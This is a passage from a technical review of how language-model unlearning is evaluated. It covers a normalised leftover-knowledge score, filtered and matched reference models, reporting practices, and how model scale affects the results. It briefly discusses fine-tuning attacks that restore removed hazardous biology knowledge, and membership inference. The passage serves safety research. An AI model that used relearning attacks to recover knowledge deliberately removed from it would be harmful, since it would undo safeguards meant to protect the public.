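The unlearning method has to start from the unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so their comparison measures what RMU adds to filtering, not whether RMU can remove medical knowledge from a model that learned it.

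### A normalised score

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested whether facts unlearned in one language stay available in others. To compare results across models and languages, they express the knowledge left over as a fraction of the gap between the original model and the reference:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{reference}}}$$

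An $R$ of 1 means that unlearning changed nothing, and an $R$ of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the reference. On the topic questions above, method A scores (26 − 32)/(50 − 32) = −0.33 and method B scores (35 − 32)/(50 − 32) = +0.17. Method A looks better because its accuracy on the topic is lower, but it is twice as far from the reference. If the test had 868 questions, like the harder multiple-choice version of WMDP, the sampling error on A's 6-point gap would be about 2.2 points, so A's accuracy probably is below the reference.

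Skow and colleagues apply $R$ to likelihoods (the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer) rather than to accuracies. They also use a separate fine-tuning reference for each original model. The formula works for accuracies and filtered models too, but accuracy rarely falls far below chance. On a four-option test, a model that guesses gets about 25%, so $R$ in this example can hardly fall below −0.39. A wrecked model would score about the same as method A.

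Averaging $R$ over several tests can hide failures, because positive and negative values cancel. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in one language with gradient difference removed 110.5% of the gap on average when they asked and scored the questions in other languages ($R$ of about −0.1), but left 26% of the gap in the worst language. RMU matched the reference almost exactly in the language used for unlearning, removing 100.2% of the gap, but removed only 63.5% on average in the others. Reporting $R$ for each test, or averaging its absolute value, is safer.

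$R$ is also misleading where the filter made little difference. The strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 43.21% on MMLU and the unfiltered one 44.92%. An unlearned model that scored 43.9% would have an $R$ of 0.40, which suggests a serious failure, although it would be only 0.7 percentage points above the filtered model. For general ability, and often for neighbouring subjects, the difference in percentage points is easier to interpret. For relearning, the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets serves the same purpose as $R$, giving ln(40/300) ≈ −2.0 for method A and ln(180/300) ≈ −0.5 for method B.

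### What to report

Yoon and colleagues recommend that any paper claiming unlearning describe where its reference model came from. Ideally, the reference is retrained without the forget set, using the same hyperparameters, such as learning rate and batch size. If that isn't feasible, they accept the best available proxy, provided the paper explains what the proxy does and doesn't approximate. Their examples are a model retrained from the same fine-tuning stage, a smaller-scale retraining study, and the strongest checkpoint from before the forget set entered training.

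Their examples don't include a filtered model, but the same kind of statement would suit one. A study using the *Deep Ignorance* model might state that its reference is a single model with 6.9 billion weights, that filtering with a keyword list removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, that most of those documents were probably harmless, and that the model was trained twice on some of the remaining text. Readers could then judge which differences from the unlearned model to take seriously.

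They also want papers to report usefulness relative to the reference. In the invented table, method A lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by 9 points. The filtered model also scored 3 points lower than the original, so only 6 points are attributed to the method. A paper that compared the unlearned model only with the original would attribute all 9 to it.

They further recommend directly comparing the two models' probabilities, running membership inference attacks, and checking with paraphrased and adversarial prompts. They also suggest testing on new tasks that depend on a skill the forget set may have taught, and testing whether the unlearned model regains the knowledge through further fine-tuning faster than the reference learns it.

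### Unlearning methods scored against a matched pair

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) built matched pairs of models by adding text instead of removing it. "Standard" models were pretrained on an ordinary English corpus, and "perturbed" models on the same corpus with planted book passages, biographies and test questions. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

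To plant a passage, they inserted it between two documents in a training sequence and cut the sequence back to its usual length. Both models therefore trained on the same number of tokens, and almost all of the text was identical. The planted text makes up only 0.016% of the larger corpus. They also deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted text, so that neither model could learn it from copies elsewhere. As a result, the difference between the two models' training data is limited to the target text much more closely than it would be with a topic filter.

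The unlearning test used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues took book passages and biographies that each appear 256 times in the training data. Half became the forget set, and the other half served as similar text that the model should retain. For unseen examples, they used passages and biographies that they had collected or written in the same way but never added to the training data. They tried many settings of RMU, SatImp and representation rerouting (the technique behind circuit breaking), with WikiText as the retain set for each method.

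The target was for the unlearned model to score like the standard model on the forget set and like the perturbed model on everything else. No method achieved this. All moved towards the standard model on the forget set, but their scores on the near neighbours and the unseen examples also deteriorated. SatImp came closest most often. When Wei and colleagues used the near neighbours as the retain set, the overall pattern was similar, but RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

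The combined target matters because the standard model lacks all the planted text, including the near neighbours. A study that used the standard model alone as the reference would have counted damage to the neighbours as progress. A topic filter that removes too much creates the same problem, which is harder to correct because nobody has a clean list of the documents the filter should have kept.

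The unseen examples can also be used to set the target. Wei and colleagues chose at random which texts to plant, so the unseen biographies should be as hard to guess, on average, as the forgotten ones. The perturbed model's average score on the unseen biographies estimates how a model would do on the forgotten ones if it had trained on all the other planted text. The standard model might do slightly worse, because it was never trained on biographies in this format.

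These results concern text that a model was trained on 256 times, while the text in a deletion request may appear only once or a few times. An attacker who looked only at the perturbed model's loss could barely tell biographies planted once from unseen ones (AUC 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.90 for biographies planted 16 times and 1.0 for those planted 64 times. For a biography that appears once, the original model and the reference are so close on this measure that $R$ would be mostly noise.

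Several other studies had both filtered and unlearned models but treated the two methods as rival defences, so they always counted more resistance to relearning as better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering was 10 times more robust to fine-tuning attacks than a leading unlearning method. If the unlearned model needs a tenth as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, its relearning score is ln(1/10) ≈ −2.3, close to the −1.9 for RMU in the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues. The two results come from different topics, models and recovery tests, but in both the unlearned model relearned much too fast to match a filtered one.

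### Models that researchers can use now

| Models | Weights | What the reference lacks | What the researcher has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Biology that the filter flagged | Examples to unlearn, and any later training stages |
| *Hubble* | 1 billion and 8 billion | All the planted text | A combined target that protects the near neighbours |
| OLMo and Pythia | 7 billion and 2.8 billion in the study below | No filtered version | A filtered pretraining run |

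The *Deep Ignorance* models are the most suitable of these for studying topic removal. O'Brien and colleagues also released versions with circuit breaking, so a researcher could evaluate that method without running it. Researchers can apply for access to the 24,453 WMDP papers used to build the keyword list, which can serve as the forget set. None of the models has had formal instruction tuning, so a study of chat models would need to give the filtered and unfiltered models the same later training.

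Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, avoided the need for a filtered model by adding the material to unlearn through fine-tuning. They chose the open models OLMo-2-1124-7B and Pythia-2.8B because their training corpora are public, so they could check that the material was absent from pretraining. One dataset mixed 52,000 ordinary instructions with 5,000 that began with "Howdy!" and had science-fiction answers. Like TOFU, this method tests only the removal of recently learned material.

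The Pythia project also published the order of its training data, so someone could remove a topic and repeat the run. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training a filtered Pythia-2.8B on about 310 billion tokens would take roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a little under a quarter of the estimate for a *Deep Ignorance* model. Pythia-6.9B has the same architecture as the *Deep Ignorance* models, but it was trained on a different corpus, so it can't replace their unfiltered model.

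### The limits of one pair

A pair built by filtering usually covers one topic, so a *Deep Ignorance* model can't be used to judge whether a method has removed knowledge of cyberattacks. To avoid training a new model for each topic, researchers could filter several unrelated topics out of one model's training data and test each topic with its own questions. Wei and colleagues found some support for this approach. They trained three smaller models, each with only one category of planted text, and on that category each model behaved like the one trained with all three. Their planted texts were mostly unrelated, though. If a filter removed both virology and medicine, it would be hard to tell which removal had lowered a score.

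Most pairs also come from one training run per model, and fixing the random seed does not eliminate variation between runs. Some GPU operations give slightly different results each time, so two runs with the same starting weights, data order and settings can still produce different models. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) therefore trained five additional models as a control before attributing newly extracted e-mail addresses to the removal of other addresses.

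A topic-filtered model is also the wrong reference for an individual's deletion request, because it lacks everyone else's writing on the subject too. The *Hubble* biographies come closer to this case, because each concerns a single person and the experimenters know every copy. But the people are artificial, so the result can only show whether a method works on requests of this kind, not how a commercial model should behave once a real person's posts are removed.

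### Can a small pair stand in for a large one?

Most researchers can't pretrain a pair of models as large as the biggest commercial ones, so they would like to measure the gap on small models and apply it to large ones. But the measured gap changes with model size, so they can't assume it will be the same in large models.

Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model's loss on medical text falls more slowly with added compute than an unfiltered model's does. Suppose the unfiltered loss is 3.0 nats at a small size and shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.10}$, where $C$ is compute, while the filtered loss is 3.2 nats and shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$. With 100 times as much compute, the losses are 1.89 and 2.54, so the gap has grown from 0.2 nats to 0.65. A researcher who used the small pair's gap as the target for unlearning a large model would stop far too early. Training pairs at four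 or five sizes would let the researcher fit both curves and extend them, but the extension would fail if the trend reverses in very capable models, as Rathi and Radford warn it might.

Wei and colleagues found that the 8-billion-weight models memorised planted text from fewer copies than the 1-billion-weight models. They also found that models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. Large commercial models have both more weights and larger corpora, so one effect widens the gap and the other narrows it.

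$R$ is more likely than the raw gap to carry over across model sizes, because it divides by the gap at each size, but whether it does may depend on the method. In Glarou and Jaggi's relearning tests, models with filtering and RMU needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as models with filtering alone at all four sizes, so using the smallest pair to predict the result for the largest would have been accurate to within about 10%. For suppression during pretraining, the same prediction would have been wrong by a factor of nearly seven.

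Researchers could test this directly with the *Hubble* models by running several unlearning methods on the 1-billion-weight pair, using the results to predict $R$ for each method on the 8-billion-weight pair, and then measuring $R$ there. Wei and colleagues ran their unlearning methods only on the largest perturbed model. If the predictions held for some methods and failed for others, researchers would know which claims from small pairs to trust, at least up to 8 billion weights. Without this check, results from a small pair are reasonable evidence that a method overshoots or leaves knowledge behind, but poor evidence of how much it would do so in a model a hundred times larger.
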